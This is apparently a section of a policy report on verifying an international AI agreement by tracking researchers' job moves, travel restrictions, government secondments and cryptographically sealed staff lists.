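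Another Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that same autumn. The two men's names differ by one character in Chinese but are spelled the same in English. A careless clerk, or software that compared English spellings, might have matched OpenAI's exit notice for one with DeepMind's entry notice for the other and closed the query. A permanent number for each person would have prevented this.

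If a researcher moves to a country outside the agreement, no one there will file an entry notice. The researcher would still have to send the first state a yearly confirmation during the two years of active reporting proposed earlier, but that state could do little to enforce this against someone who has settled abroad and doesn't plan to return. The verifying body could look for the person's name in papers and company announcements, and intelligence agencies might help.

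Member states could also limit what the researcher can do at the new workplace. Scher and colleagues propose export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, with sanctions and visa bans as further pressure. Training a frontier model would be hard in a country without chips, but a small group might still be able to work on algorithms there. They also believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. If so, this gap would be widest in the first years.

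### Chinese limits on foreign travel

A handover can begin only if the first state lets the person leave. China has tightened control over AI staff's travel in stages. In 2025 officials advised leading founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their trips abroad. In May 2026 The Straits Times reported that agencies had begun requiring certain founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling.

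By late September, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Accounts of the rules rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not answer questions about them. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the rules cover.

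Chinese officials reportedly decide which AI specialists need approval to travel by their importance to the country, not simply their seniority or employer, and plan to add more people. If so, China already keeps and updates a list of leading AI specialists, though for a purpose unrelated to arms control. It would be unlikely to share the list. But if journalists identified a researcher who needed approval to travel and China's declaration omitted that person, the verifying body would have good reason to ask why.

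A separate regulation on exit and entry took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists its aims as orderly border administration, travellers' rights and national security. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets ministries bar a citizen from leaving if the person has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits two other kinds of exit ban to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They can skip this if it might affect national security, though a researcher would probably most need the reasons and explanation in those cases.

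In Song and Guan's view, the regulation creates no general system of exit approval, and officials may not stop someone from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer. They distinguish a formal ban, which border officers enforce, from an organisation's internal rules on approving trips and keeping staff passports. The National Immigration Administration also says the rules do not affect normal travel, according to *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. If the lawyers are right, the approvals that Bloomberg describes must have some other basis, which its sources do not identify.

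Governments can also keep people in the country without a formal ban. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes Chinese passport requirements that resemble those in force before 2002, when applicants had to pass a "political examination". Some residents appear to face extra obstacles only because their neighbours emigrated illegally.

The case of the start-up Manus shows how an exit ban could make a declaration wrong. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Straits Times, barred two co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. If they normally worked in Singapore, Singapore's entries for them would have become misleading after a month. Neither founder had changed jobs, so no employer would have reported a departure. The absence notice for anyone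 away more than 30 days would have covered them if it recorded the country where they were.

### American visa and export rules

The United States does not require its AI researchers to get approval before they travel. Its rules mainly cover foreign staff and technology. The export regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export to that employee's home country. Published research is exempt, so this "deemed export" rule matters more for chip design than for most AI papers. Since October 2022 American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if they live there.

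The visa system already produces something close to event notifications. A company that hires a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must file a petition naming the person, even if that person already holds the visa through another employer. The company must also certify whether it needs an export licence to share its technology with the recruit. The government therefore learns of many foreign researchers' moves between American laboratories, while citizens and permanent residents can change jobs without any such filing.

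Visas can also interrupt a handover. In September 2025 a presidential proclamation required a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, initially for 12 months. A researcher who had resigned in Beijing or London might wait months while a company decided whether to pay. The register would need a status for people waiting for visas, or the verifying body would repeat its query every month.

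### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The article doesn't give foreigners a right to enter a country, so an American visa refusal does not in itself breach it. The United States has ratified the Covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

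The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, reads the national security exception strictly. In its General Comment 27 of 1999, it wrote that a state could not justify stopping someone from leaving merely because the person holds state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view under its own convention in 2006, when it ruled against Russia in the case of Bartik, who had worked at a rocket design bureau. The court reasoned that someone who wants to betray a secret can do it without going abroad.

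That reasoning applies well to a training method, which a researcher could email, but less well to skill, which goes wherever the researcher goes. A government might therefore argue that it has to keep the researcher as well as the secret. But this argument would let a state detain any citizen whose talents a rival might want, which would remove most of the protection Article 12 provides.

By these standards, the Chinese regulation is easier to defend than the reported approval list. The regulation is public and applies only after a violation, though a ban with no end date would be hard to call proportionate. The approval list seems to have no published criteria, and it now covers relatives who have not been accused of anything. China's human rights action plan of June 2026 promised to "prevent and rectify" unlawful limits on the movement of relatives of people involved in crimes, according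 to Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders*. That promise does not cover the families of AI executives.

### Reporting a move without asking permission

As with other job changes, a declaration needs only a report of the move, not permission for it. A reporting duty is much easier to reconcile with Article 12 than a permission requirement, but researchers have reason to doubt that the two will stay separate. Some Chinese engineers already had to report their trips before the approval system appeared.

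China's technology export rules are developing in the same order. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Companies had to start registering such exports that day, although the ministries were still taking comments on the list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the registration as a way to gather data before deciding what to license. Companies must register when they sell or license a technology abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. A researcher taking a foreign job does not by itself trigger registration, but the commerce ministry can add other triggers.

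The best way to keep officials from using the notice to stop someone at the airport is to make it due within seven days after that person starts work abroad. The old employer's departure notice could arrive earlier, so it should go to the authority that keeps the register and not to the border police. The penalty for a late notice should be a fine, never the loss of a passport. The form should also leave out the traveller's route, because the Human Rights Committee lists demands for exact itineraries among the barriers that concern it.

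Some governments would want notice before an expert leaves for a country outside the agreement, which would give them a few weeks to ask questions or persuade the person to stay. But advance notice would also give every member state a chance to block departures, as some already do, and inspectors could check most moves just as well afterwards.

None of this would stop a government from using another law to keep its researchers in the country, but the agreement could at least require it to tell the verifying body when it has barred a covered person from leaving. Otherwise, if no news followed an exit notice, that body couldn't tell whether the researcher had joined a secret project or been prevented from leaving.

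### Routes into government

Moves into government are harder to see, because many of the people involved never leave their company. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve officers in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. A rule requiring notice only on departure would have missed all of them. A register of people would list the Army as a second employer.

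Other government posts are full-time but temporary. The US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025, aims to place about 1,000 technologists in government for terms of up to two years. Managers at partner companies can take leave to join. Under the register described earlier, a company would report this leave without giving a reason, so a manager seconded to a defence agency would appear the same in the register as one on parental leave unless the agency also filed a hiring notice.

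Moves to national AI safety and security institutes are more public. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British institute, and Paul Christiano, also formerly at OpenAI, joined its American counterpart in 2024. These institutes mainly test frontier models, so their staff might count only as working in an adjacent area. Inspectors would still want to know who they are, because they may have examined unreleased models from several companies. Governments already announce senior appointments to these institutes, so they would lose little by declaring them.

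### Why a state would withhold names

Military and intelligence posts are different because the information that proves a state is complying may also help an adversary, a trade-off between transparency and security that Harack and colleagues describe. They cite research on Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that their findings about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime.

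According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the inspectors learn beyond what they need, and how much the other side could find out by itself. Even a name and a post can be sensitive and can tell inspectors more than they need to know. If a defence ministry declared that six specialists in making models run on small devices had joined a drone laboratory, a rival would learn what the laboratory was building and which six people its spies could approach. Harack and colleagues add that inspections could expose a bluff, so a state might also hide a programme because it is weaker than rivals believe.

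The third factor has the opposite effect. The Army published the names of its four officers, so declaring them would reveal nothing new. But American law makes it a crime to disclose the identities of covert intelligence staff, so Congress would have to change that law before the United States could report every name and post.

### Four ways to report government work

An agreement could ask for different amounts of detail about people who move from a covered project into government.

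| Form of report | What the verifying body can detect | What it cannot detect | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and post | A person missing from the declared post; a group moving to one site | Secret duties behind a true job title | Who works where, and on what |
| "Entered government service" | Which laboratory lost whom, and several people leaving one group together | What they do now | Who joined, but not which agency |
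| Numbers only | An unusual rise in the total | Who moved, or one person swapped for another | The approximate size of the effort |
| Sealed list | Nothing at first; later, whether the state has changed its account | People whom the state left off | Almost nothing until the state opens it |

Suppose three covered researchers normally join a government each month, and one March twelve more do, all from the same training team. With full names and posts, inspectors could ask to meet the researchers at work. The bare entry would show that a whole team had gone into government, and the verifying body could ask why. With only yearly totals, the body would see 48 people instead of 36, an increase a recruitment campaign could easily explain. A sealed list would show nothing until somebody opened it.

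Totals may also protect people less than they appear to, because the laboratory would still report its departures by name. A rival could trace most of those people through their new employers or their publications, and would guess that the government had hired the rest.

Bare entries seem the best minimum for most posts, since they let the verifying body account for each departure without naming an agency. A few people would need more protection. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could at first exempt a limited number of sites or computing tasks from scrutiny and reduce the number later. Each state could likewise be allowed to withhold, say, 20 names. Using this allowance would still reveal something, because a state that suddenly withheld all 20 names would attract attention.

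### How a sealed list works

A sealed list uses the commitments described earlier for company staff files. The state files a cryptographic fingerprint of the list now and keeps the list itself. Harack and colleagues take this escrow idea from a 2019 proposal by Philippe, Glaser and Felten for treaty declarations. However, if one fingerprint covers the whole list, the state would have to show inspectors all of it to prove a single entry.

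A standard technique called a Merkle tree solves this. Officials write a line for each person, with the permanent number, post, workplace and start date, and add a random code to each line, as companies would to their staff files. A computer calculates a fingerprint for each line, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left. The state files that last fingerprint, which might be 64 characters long whether the list has 20 names or 20,000.

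Years later, the state can reveal one line, along with its random code and the few other fingerprints needed to recalculate the one on file. With 5,000 lines, this takes at most 13 other fingerprints, and the remaining 4,999 lines stay hidden. If an official had altered the line after filing, the result would not match the fingerprint on file.

A dishonest state could try to list one researcher twice, at a weather service and at a missile laboratory, and later reveal whichever entry was convenient. The agreement can prevent this by giving every permanent number one fixed place on the list, which the state either fills or marks as blank, so that each person has only one entry. The length of the list also does not show how many people work for the government, because blank places look the same as filled ones from outside.

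A defector might say in 2030 that a particular researcher spent 2028 on a forbidden training run. The verifying body would then ask the state to open the researcher's line for 2028. If the line shows a post at the weather service, the state is committed to a claim it made before the accusation, and inspectors can look for colleagues and payslips there. If the line is blank, the state has to explain why it failed to declare a government employee. The agreement would have to treat a refusal to open the line as a violation, since otherwise a guilty state would always refuse.

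Inspectors should open some entries at random, as with company staff files. Suppose 200 people have a bare entry for government service, with their posts sealed, and ten of those posts are false. If inspectors open 20 of the 200 and check each post on the spot, they have about a two in three chance of finding at least one false one. The drawback is that they learn where a tenth of these people work. Harack and colleagues suggest letting a neutral third party do the early checks in a verification scheme and, as trust grows, shortening the delay before states reveal information. A state might accept a five-year delay at first and a one-year delay later.

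A sealed list can still omit people because it, like a company's committed staff file, may be false from the start. If someone secretly works at a military laboratory and their place on the list is blank, it looks like any other blank place until other evidence connects them to the laboratory. A mathematician whom the laboratory hired straight from university, and who never worked on a declared project, would have no permanent number and so no place on the list to open.
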